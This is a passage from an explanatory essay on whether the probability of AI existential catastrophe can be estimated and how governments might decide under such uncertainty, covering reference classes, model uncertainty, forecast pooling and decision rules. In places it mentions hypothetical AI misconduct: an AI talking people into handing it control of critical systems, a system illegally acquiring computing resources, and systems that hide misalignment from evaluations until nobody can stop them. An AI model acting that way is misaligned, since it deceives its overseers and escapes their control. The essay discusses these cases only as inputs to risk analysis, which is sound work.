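Extinction raises a further problem, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. That history would look safe even if they had only been lucky. In principle, this also weakens Ord's argument that, because humanity has lasted so long, natural risks must be below about one in a thousand per century.

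### Theory

A good enough theory makes a long record of past events unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes works out that a thief is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. The thief's behaviour is otherwise predictable, so Holmes can put the chance of catching him at exactly two-thirds.

Asteroids are their exception among existential risks because theory can be combined with past frequencies. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics then help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. The extrapolation resembles titotal's line for terrorism, but it can be checked against craters, and large rocks follow the same physical laws as small ones. As titotal points out, though, the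 theory can't give the chance that people would manage to deflect the asteroid, because it doesn't cover human behaviour.

For AI, the unknowns are mostly about technology and human behaviour from the start. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain's. Narayanan and Kapoor find this method far more tenuous than anything in asteroid modelling. The estimates also leave out whether people could control such an AI.

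Others draw fault trees, which start from a disaster and work back through the events that could cause it, alone or in combination. Rowe and Beard describe one by Barrett and Baum in which a superintelligence catastrophe requires six conditions. Such a tree can show where a precaution would help, but someone still has to put a probability on each branch. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the structure of the scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against directly combining estimates that assume different conditions, periods or outcomes, so researchers can't simply pool the results of different trees.

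### Personal judgement

That leaves what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. Some imagined an AI persuading people to give it control of critical systems. Others imagined one that cooled the planet to make computers run faster and killed everyone by accident, or one that left Earth alone because it wanted resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

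*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the danger as serious but also states that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. An expert's published estimate may also differ from what the expert believes. According to Rowe and Beard, Hellman deliberately understated his estimate of the risk of nuclear war so that more people would take it seriously.

### The case for giving a number anyway

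Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". No event exactly repeats another, so every forecaster has to decide which differences matter. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander shows that different reference classes can support opposite forecasts about AI. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, which suggests that AI won't either. But Alexander says that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and AI could be counted as the next case. Trading examples like this is known as "reference class tennis".

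A rule by the mathematician Laplace turns such records into numbers. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

That gives 1/102, or about 1%, from the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, from the species. Neither is a good estimate, because most inventions had no conceivable way of killing everyone, and a species that evolves into another has not been wiped out. Still, a hundred harmless inventions can't by themselves bring the estimate much below 1%, so their record is less reassuring than it sounds.

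Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that people who refuse to give numbers still need to express degrees of doubt. Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is very unlikely, but reaching Andromeda is less likely. Percentages work like a vocabulary of a hundred words whose meanings everyone knows. A percentage also doesn't indicate how much someone knows. The chance of heads is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for one known to be biased in an unknown direction.

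Good forecasters' probabilities are also useful for one-off events. If Samotsvety gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using that figure than by picking one at random. Metaculus's collective forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% two weeks before the invasion in February 2022, while some commentators were still writing that it wouldn't happen.

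People even bet on events that have neither a track record nor a theory behind them. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) mentions a bet with Renato Renner on whether physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040. Renner stakes 100 cases of wine against Kent's one. The bet makes sense for both if Kent thinks the chance is above the break-even point of 1 in 101, or about 1%, and Renner thinks it is below.

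A Metaculus employee made a similar reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who predict that restricting AI would increase the risk. Without numbers, the employee argued, nobody can tell how large an increase they mean. The employee imagined two people who put the risk at one in a million and at 10%. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, the first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, would move only to 10.2%.

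The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack that would make the risk one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times their estimate of one in a million. If they keep that estimate and the 1% chance, an attack could raise their estimate to one in 10,000 at most. This mistake is a good argument for using numbers, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had only called the risk "negligible" and "serious".

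Governments that won't state a probability still act as if they had one. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, spending 10 billion dollars on AI breaks even if it removes 1.5% of a one-in-a-thousand risk. A government that expected the money to remove 15% of the risk, but refused to spend it because of the cost, would be acting as if the risk were below one in 10,000.

None of this fully answers Narayanan and Kapoor. They largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't object to companies or private individuals using them. But they argue that the probabilities given for AI are too poorly supported to justify public policy. A good record of forecasting impeachments doesn't give those estimates the support they lack, and neither does the fact that people can't avoid guessing.

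### What ignorance does not show

The same complaint applies to anyone who is confident that AI is safe. Alexander calls it the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" to conclude that things will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. He is criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody could foresee the effects of printing or fire either, and that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander argues that if a 100-mile-long alien starship were approaching Earth, people would have no idea what it would do and would be right to worry.

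Treating ignorance as evidence of danger is just as much a mistake. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's modesty led him to an estimate about 700 times too high.

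Alexander makes a version of Ed's mistake when he says that someone with no knowledge at all should give AI a 50% chance of destroying the world. Someone that ignorant would also have to give 50% to the possibility that AI makes everyone immortal, and another 50% to the possibility that it does neither, which adds up to 150%. Alexander himself rejects the opposite trick of listing a hundred things the aliens might do and giving each a 1% chance. (He doesn't depend on the 50% figure, because he thinks people know quite a lot, including that most technologies don't destroy the world.)

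These objections matter for the claim that the risk is at least one in a thousand. Arguing that nobody could be 99.9% sure of anything so complicated does not establish that claim, because Ed could have said the same about Yellowstone. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* calls a related move the "nontrivial probability gambit". When critics challenge an implausible claim, its defenders give it a modest probability without offering new evidence and rely on the huge stakes to justify acting on it. The complaint is fair, but a critic who prefers one in a million also needs an argument for that number.

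### When the calculation may be wrong

Doubt does have a predictable effect on very small estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

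Suppose the argument looks solid but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is now just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

This possibility is called model uncertainty, although the mistake may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin wrongly calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of the time didn't include radioactivity. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used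 metric.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

Their main case is the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists replied with three arguments, each of which would still work if the ones before it failed:

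1. Black holes that small should evaporate at once.
2. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped the ones that cosmic rays make naturally, and it is still here.
3. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues approve of this structure. If each argument had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But the arguments rely on some of the same physics, so a single mistake could affect more than one.

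They still didn't think the safety report should be treated as final. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people then alive, the total risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had offered an argument for a figure that low.

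The safety argument for the earlier Brookhaven collider had such a flaw. It limited the risk to 1 in 500 million per year and had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected analysis gave a limit of one in a trillion per year, which is 2,000 times lower, so finding a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger was there.

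The formula therefore makes a figure like one in a billion hard to defend, but it can't produce a figure of one in a thousand without further assumptions. The table shows the full risk when the calculated risk is one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | If flawed, catastrophe has a 1-in-a-million chance | 1-in-1,000 chance | 1-in-10 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
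| 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Sceptics about AI risk have no calculation that gives one in a billion, but many trust an argument such as LeCun's, that machines won't want to survive unless people make them want to. Someone who is 99% sure of that argument, and would put the risk at 10% if it were wrong, should accept an overall risk of at least one in a thousand. Someone equally sure who would otherwise put the risk at one in a thousand gets about one in 100,000. Their estimates differ because they disagree about how dangerous AI would be if LeCun were wrong, which was already the subject of their dispute.

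Doubt about an argument also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99% chance of doom, someone who is 80% sure the argument is right, and who would put the chance at 5% if it were wrong, should estimate about 80%.

### The argument that these probabilities are "non-canonical"

The Large Hadron Collider has run for years without destroying the Earth. That record hardly helps anyone choose between a yearly risk of one in a million and one in a billion, because a catastrophe in those years would be very unlikely at either rate. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from February 2026, makes the same point about AI.

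The essay calls a probability canonical if the available evidence would lead reasonable people with different theories to roughly the same figure. Asteroid impact probabilities meet this definition. In February 2025, new observations cut the odds that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth by a factor of about 800, and anyone who accepted the law of gravity had to accept the new estimate. The essay contrasts this with the dispute between Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, and Yudkowsky, who compares it to an approaching asteroid. Another year without a catastrophe would be consistent with both views.

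Bayes' rule shows why this matters. For two rival models, one fearful and one hopeful, it says

new odds = old odds × P(evidence given fearful) / P(evidence given hopeful)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence leaves the odds almost where they were.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe once AI surpasses people is 30% on the fearful model and 0.1% on the hopeful one. AI is too weak to do that much harm before then, so the chance of catastrophe in any earlier year is 0.1% on the fearful model and 0.01% on the hopeful one. The likelihood ratio of the fearful model to the hopeful one is then 0.999/0.9999, or 0.9991, for a year without catastrophe and 0.991 for ten such years.

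An optimist who starts with a 1% credence in the fearful model estimates the eventual risk at 0.4%, and a pessimist who starts at 80% estimates it at 24%. After ten quiet years, their credences in the fearful model are 0.99% and 79.9%, and the optimist's estimate of the risk is unchanged to the nearest tenth of a percent. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 60, entirely because of their different starting credences.

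The essay explains the different starting points by comparing each worldview to a programming language. An idea that takes a few words in one may need a long explanation in another. Under the formal version of Occam's razor that Yudkowsky used in the mugging story, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's probability, so nine bits are more than enough to turn the optimist's odds into the pessimist's. Narayanan and Kapoor hold one of these worldviews themselves, and their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, discusses how hard it is to understand one worldview when you're committed to another.

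New evidence can even widen a disagreement. In the essay's example, a company releases a model that finds a large number of unknown security flaws in software. Someone with Yudkowsky's outlook becomes more worried because they think AI capabilities are advancing faster than our ability to control them, while someone with Bostrom's becomes less worried because they expect the warning to make regulators act in time. If every piece of evidence brought two people one bit closer together, nine pieces would close a gap of nine bits. If 45% of the pieces pushed them one bit apart instead, closing the gap would take about 90 pieces on average, and if more than half did, they would probably never agree.

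The essay also argues that nobody can define the event precisely enough to calculate its probability. If an existential catastrophe means the *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, no finite observation can confirm it, because people might still recover later. This part of the argument is weaker because extinction is much easier to recognise than a permanent loss of control. An asteroid strike that leaves survivors also raises the same problem of definition, so the problem doesn't distinguish AI from asteroids.

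### Does recent evidence favour either model?

The essay is right about quiet years, but the two models also make other predictions. One reader objected that people who argue about AI doom are really arguing about algorithms, economics and politics, on which there is plenty of evidence. The author replied that evidence is useful only if the two models give it different probabilities. That is correct, and we can check whether they do for any particular result.

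Some of the evidence supports the author. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in November 2025, brought together the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI taking over AI research and soon becoming superintelligent, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

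Both camps thought that by 2027 or 2028 AI might beat human experts on nearly all the benchmarks then in use. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both also expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. So a record test score, a failed booking or an alarming safety evaluation is about equally likely under either view.

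The outcomes of the 2022 tournament's AI questions do favour the experts. Counted as a single surprise, they were two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the high-risk model predicts the same AI progress as the experts did, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the optimist's credence in that model from 1% to about 3%, and their estimate of the risk from 0.4% to about 1%.

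Evidence has also counted against the most dramatic predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, changes the scenario expected in two years would take about three. This is a reason to doubt the scenario's dates, but little reason to think such changes are decades away, and the pace in 2025 is weak evidence of the pace in 2026.

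Part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments rather than from deep assumptions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety ideas were the least concerned. Some of them might change their minds if they read the arguments, but perhaps only people who are already worried read them.

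The likelihood ratio can therefore differ from 1, but most of the useful evidence is about how fast AI is improving, and much less is about whether a very capable system would turn against people. If rapid progress makes catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress does, as the 2026 expert survey suggested, the optimist's and the pessimist's probabilities would still differ by a factor of 12 once the question of speed was settled.

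### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

As a remedy, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that rival camps name events that would come before a catastrophe and agree beforehand which way each event should move their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system that illegally acquires 100 million dollars' worth of computing resources on its own. If the camps wait until after the event, each can interpret it to fit what it already believes, as with the software flaws.

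Suppose the optimist and the pessimist agree that such a theft has a 40% chance of happening within five years if the pessimist's model is right, and a 2% chance if the optimist's is. The likelihood ratio in favor of the pessimist's model is then 20 if the theft happens and about 0.61 if it doesn't.

| | Optimist's estimate of the risk | Pessimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.4% | 24% |
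| After ten quiet years | 0.4% | 24% |
| If the warning sign appears | 5.1% | 30% |
| If five years pass without it | 0.3% | 21% |

If the theft happens, the optimist's estimate rises almost thirteenfold and the two estimates end up within a factor of six of each other. If it doesn't, both estimates fall slightly and remain about as far apart as before. The optimist gives the theft only a 2.4% chance, so they don't expect to learn much from the agreement.

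Researchers ran into this problem when they brought the "concerned" and "skeptical" forecasters together. The participants looked for questions, to be answered by 2030, that would most change their estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap of 20 percentage points by only about one point. A longer list of agreed signs would do better, particularly if it included fairly common events. Ten independent results that each favoured one model by a factor of 1.5 would together favour it by a factor of 58.

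The two camps behind Asterisk's joint article are working on measures that could distinguish between the futures they predict. Narayanan and Kapoor already agree that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if, within the next decade, someone develops and deploys AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can. But that evidence would come late, because on the fearful model the most dangerous period would already have begun.

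Some pessimists expect a capable system to behave well until nobody can stop it, so they won't agree that a warning must come before a catastrophe. The essay's requirement is stronger than necessary. A warning sign is useful if both sides agree that it is more likely on one model than on the other. A pessimist who expects most dangerous systems to hide can still agree that catching one stealing computing power would be bad news.

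## How should one decide when the probability cannot be pinned down?

Suppose a government trusts two models of AI risk equally. One gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other gives one in a million. Their ordinary average is about 0.5%, five times the one in a thousand used in the popular argument. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is one in 10,000, a tenth of that figure. With 8.2 billion people alive, the average amounts to 41 million expected deaths and the geometric mean to 820,000. Switching formulas could therefore change the government's policy even if it had learned nothing new about AI.

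### Which average?

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary average with a simple case. If exactly one of the models is right and nobody knows which, there is an even chance that the risk is 1% and an even chance that it is one in a million. The overall probability is then

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.005

and no other answer is consistent with those assumptions.

The main alternative, logarithmic pooling, takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so for rare events the odds and the probability are almost equal. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this method gives real influence to experts who report very low probabilities, whereas those experts have little influence on an ordinary average. If the lower estimate were one in a trillion instead of one in a million,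 the average would still be 0.5%, but the geometric mean would fall to one in 10 million.

Whether a very low number deserves that much influence depends on where it came from. In the discussion of *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one commenter simulated experts who watch the same evidence but stop at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme forecasts, so logarithmic pooling did better than the ordinary average. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in 10. The ordinary average is about one in 100, which would make the ticket well worth buying.

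But the same numbers can come from a case where the tenth person is right. Suppose ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine calculate a chance of one in 100 million from the sequence's length. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus, and says one in 10. Someone who saw only the forecasts could not tell the two cases apart.

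Each method also fails one of two consistency tests, and according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can pass both. Logarithmic pooling can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Pooling the odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling the numbers fixes the total, but then the answer to one question depends on which other questions are asked.

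When new evidence arrives, the ordinary average gives consistent results only if the government also updates its confidence in each model. Suppose a warning sign appears that is 1,000 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. Averaging the two models and then updating gives 83%. Updating each model first, to 91% and 0.1%, and then averaging them with equal weights gives 46%. The second figure is lower because equal weights ignore the warning's bearing on which model to trust. The warning was about 11 times as likely under the pessimistic model as under the optimistic one, so the government should now be 92% sure of the pessimistic model. With the new weights, the second calculation also gives 83%. Logarithmic pooling gives 9% in either order, without any change in the weights.

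Sevilla (2021), in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, recommends the geometric mean of the odds as a default, partly because it beat the ordinary average in the two large comparisons he knew of. Those comparisons are weak evidence here, since the usual scoring rules barely penalize an error in a very small probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) makes the more general point that the choice of method should depend on how people will judge the forecasts. A government that wants to prevent deaths should care about expected deaths, which are proportional to the probability, not its logarithm.

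Sevilla intends his default for forecasters who have each weighed all the evidence, including the chance that their own model is wrong. For models with mutually exclusive assumptions, he recommends the ordinary average. A reader asked him about extinction estimates that spanned many orders of magnitude because they came from different curves fitted to the same data. Sevilla again preferred the average, because ruling out the worst case mattered most, but he advised reporting both figures.

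The ordinary average also seems the better choice for rival models of AI risk, but it requires trusting them equally. With a weighted average, the combined risk is above one in a thousand as long as the higher-risk model has more than about a 10% chance of being right. With geometric pooling, that model would need about three-quarters of the weight to reach the same threshold.

Most published estimates are close enough together that the method of combining them matters less. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts and superforecasters gave median probabilities of 3% and 0.38% for extinction by AI, which combine to 1.7% with the ordinary average and 1.1% with the geometric one. Even the "concerned" and "skeptical" groups' estimates of 20% and 0.12% combine to 10% with the ordinary average and 1.7% with the geometric one. The choice of formula can bring the combined estimate below one in a thousand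 only if someone gives serious weight to a much lower figure.

### Three options and two models

To compare decision rules, suppose the US government can do nothing, fund research or halt AI development. At 10 million dollars a life, a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would be a loss of 3,400 trillion dollars. Research would cost 10 billion dollars and remove 5% of the risk. A halt would cost 5 trillion dollars, about a sixth of a year's GDP, and remove half of it.

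These figures are only illustrative. The research figure is less optimistic than Kosonen's estimate that a billion dollars would remove 1% of the risk, but far more optimistic than Jones's baseline, under which the research wouldn't be worth funding even if the risk were 1%. The loss from a halt could be much larger if AI would have brought anything like the medical benefits Bostrom hopes for.

| Gain compared with doing nothing | Risk is 1% | Risk is one in a million | Average (0.5%) | Geometric mean (one in 10,000) |
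|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund research | +1.7 trillion dollars | −9.8 billion | +840 billion | +7 billion |
| Halt development | +12 trillion | −5 trillion | +3.5 trillion | −4.8 trillion |

Someone who maximises expected value should choose the halt if they use the ordinary average, but research if they use the geometric mean. The case for research depends much less on the weight given to each model. Research beats doing nothing if the pessimistic model has at least a 0.6% chance of being right, while a halt beats research only if that chance is at least about a third.

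### Refusing to pick a number

Some decision theorists think that when the evidence doesn't single out one probability, people should use the whole range, called an imprecise probability. Here the range runs from one in a million to 1%. This approach requires a new decision rule, because an option can have a high expected value at one end of the range and a low one at the other.

The best-known rule is maximin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalised in 1989. It calculates each option's expected value for every probability in the range and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. Each of the three options has its lowest expected value when the risk is 1%. The expected loss is then 34 trillion dollars if the government does nothing, 32.3 trillion if it funds research and 22 trillion if it halts development, so the rule favours the halt.

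In this example, following the cautious rule has the same effect as assuming that the pessimistic model is right. Evidence for the optimistic model makes no difference unless it is strong enough to exclude 1% from the range. Anyone who could get a 20% estimate included in the range would control the decision. So under this rule people would argue about which probabilities are reasonable instead of what the probability is, and people who disagree about AI disagree about that too.

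Another cautious rule gives the opposite result. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people with imprecise probabilities should stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better on every probability in the range. At a probability of one in a million, research loses 9.8 billion dollars and a halt loses 5 trillion, so under this rule the government should do nothing. The evidence about AI can't settle whether it is better to guard against the worst outcome, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does, or against acting without a clear reason, as Bewley's does.

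### When precautions are dangerous too

The precautionary principle is the version of this idea most familiar to governments. In the weak form that countries adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. That is hard to dispute, but whether a measure against AI risk is cost-effective depends on the missing probability. In a strong form, nobody may go ahead with a technology until they have shown that it is safe, which would require a halt.

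The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids everything, because precautions have risks as well. For example, going ahead with AI might cause a catastrophe, but halting it might delay medicines that would have saved millions of lives. Anyone who has to prove an option safe before choosing it can't choose either. Sunstein thinks people find guidance in the principle only because they notice some of the dangers and overlook the others. He has still defended extra caution against catastrophes, as long as regulators count the risks of every option.

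The decision is harder if a precaution might increase the risk it is meant to reduce. Safety research could make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development, and a halt could backfire in the ways Bostrom lists. Suppose that either measure would raise the risk by as much if it backfired as it would lower it if it worked. At the average risk of 0.5%, research is still worth its cost if its chance of helping is above 50.6%, while the halt is worth its cost only if its chance of helping is at least 79%. If the average risk were only 0.1%, the halt wouldn't be worth its cost even if it were certain to help.

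Once backfiring is a serious possibility, maximin recommends doing nothing instead. The worst case for the halt is now a 1.5% risk plus the cost of halting, a loss of 56 trillion dollars. Research could lose 35.7 trillion, while doing nothing still loses 34 trillion. Doing nothing is therefore the most cautious choice, which illustrates Sunstein's objection.

A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that a government needs to know the difference between the risk with a policy and the risk without it, which a single forecast of catastrophe doesn't provide. For an asteroid, the risk without a policy is the chance of impact if nobody intervenes, but AI has no such baseline because companies would try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them. Forecasters could still estimate the risk under two named policies,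 as the 2026 expert panel did for slow and rapid progress, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk. But few published estimates compare policies in this way, and a government can't use them to work out the benefit of a halt.

### Discounting weak estimates

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of GiveWell, argued against taking expected-value estimates literally when the evidence for them is poor. Someone who hears that a project is wonderfully effective should first ask how effective such projects usually are. They should then move from that starting point, the prior, only as far as the quality of the new estimate warrants. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution, then

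new estimate = prior + *k* × (claimed value − prior)

where *k* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²), *s* is the spread of true values among similar projects, and *e* is the typical error in the claim.

At the average risk of 0.5%, the research returns 85 dollars for every dollar spent. Suppose similar projects typically return one dollar, give or take a factor of three, and the 85-dollar estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Measured in powers of ten, *s* is 0.5, *e* is 2 and *k* is about 0.06, so the estimate shrinks to 1.30 dollars. If the estimate were as reliable as the prior, it would shrink only to about 9 dollars.

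Karnofsky's method keeps people from making up for weak evidence by claiming enormous benefits, because a larger claim can lower the estimated value. Suppose the prior is centred on zero with a spread of 1, and the likely error in a claim is as large as the claim itself. The method then reduces a claimed value of 1 to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to 0.001.

When the evidence is this weak, however, the prior makes nearly all of the decision. The halt's claimed return of 1.70 dollars per dollar shrinks to 1.03 if large government measures usually break even. If sweeping bans usually return only 50 cents, it shrinks to 54 cents. The dispute about AI then becomes a dispute about which past policies resemble a halt, which is the reference-class problem again. (Karnofsky himself later came to regard AI as one of the most important risks of the century, so the method doesn't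 commit anyone to dismissing it.)

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser instead separate probability from confidence. They suggest that an analyst who gives a probability should also say how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor cite their work and think that forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them.

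Low confidence in a 0.5% estimate is not a reason to treat the probability as lower. If a government had to decide once and could never learn more, the expected loss would be the same whether the 0.5% was a rough guess or well established. Confidence matters when the government can wait or change course later. An astronomer's early estimate of 0.5% for a newly discovered asteroid may fall to zero a week later, which is a strong reason not to launch a mission yet.

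### Reasons the public can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor think people who search for the right decision rule overlook a political problem. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A minister has to explain the decision to the people it burdens, which matters most when the burden is uneven. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would require particular companies and users to give up something valuable because of a speculative danger.

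*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* recommends measures that fit a wide range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The biological measures in Shulman and Thornley's package would qualify, and so would better computer security, which protects against criminals as well as rogue AI. The paper also recommends that governments change how they make policy so that they can respond faster to new evidence.

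This is too strict as a minimum standard for every policy. A government that had applied it to asteroids would have struggled to justify the DART mission, which has few uses apart from deflecting an asteroid. The illustrative research programme also fails the standard, because it loses 9.8 billion dollars if the risk is one in a million. The standard is similar to Bewley's rule in that it rejects any policy that isn't worthwhile at the lowest risk estimate in the range.

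One reader accepted the standard and asked whether policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is *high*. This is a fair demand, because if nobody knows the probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, nobody can rule out that it is high. If the risk is 1%, a policy that removes only a twentieth of it leaves an expected loss of more than 32 trillion dollars.

The two tests together favour measures that do some good at low cost now and make stronger action possible later. A government could require companies to report serious incidents, pay experts to test new systems and plan how it would stop a dangerous project. These steps would waste little money if the danger is imaginary, and they could save a lot of time if it is real, although they would not then be enough.

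The argument from legitimacy is strongest against a halt and much weaker against research. Taxpayers fund many projects that some reasonable people think pointless, and a research grant doesn't restrict anyone. Legitimacy can also count in favour of restrictions, because people who would die in an AI catastrophe have an interest in their own safety, and disagreement about the probability is a weak justification for ignoring that interest.

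### Paying to find out

In the example so far, the government has had to choose immediately. If it could first find out which model was right, it would halt development in the fearful case, for a gain of 12 trillion dollars, and do nothing in the hopeful case. At even odds, the expected gain would be 6 trillion dollars, compared with 3.5 trillion for halting at once. The information is therefore worth up to 2.5 trillion dollars, although the information alone doesn't make anyone safer.

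No real study would be so conclusive. Suppose a study identifies the right model 80% of the time, and the government halts development if the result favours the fearful model and funds research otherwise. The expected gain is about 4.5 trillion dollars, so the study is worth about a trillion. But a catastrophe may happen before the results are in. If a halt can prevent only the remaining risk, waiting for the study is worthwhile only if less than about 14% of the total risk comes before the results.

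Astronomers could wait for better data on 2024 YR4 because the possible impact was almost eight years away. Nobody can be sure of having that much time with AI. Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control even over the next few months, because AI systems that help to improve AI might suddenly produce much more powerful ones. If she is right, better data is still extremely valuable, but it makes sense to slow down AI development while collecting it.

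People need less confidence to take a step they can reverse. In the example, a halt that the government can never lift is better than doing nothing only if the fearful model has at least a 29% chance of being right. If the government will learn which model is right after incurring a tenth of the cost, and can lift the halt if it is the hopeful one, a 4% chance is enough, because the government risks only 0.5 trillion dollars instead of 5 trillion. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this benefit of keeping options open in a 1974 paper about developing natural land.

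That calculation assumes that we will learn in time which model of AI risk is right, but years without incident provide very little evidence about this. A halt might also be hard to lift once officials and rival industries had come to depend on it. Some of the harm it causes would be permanent, such as the deaths of people waiting for a cure. Still, an existential catastrophe is permanent by definition, while most of the losses from a short delay are temporary.

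Companies have already taken some reversible steps. Cotra reports that after a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to improve safety. Because they can speed it up again whenever they like, the slowdown is easy to justify on weak evidence, but outsiders can't rely on it to last.

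### Who has to prove what

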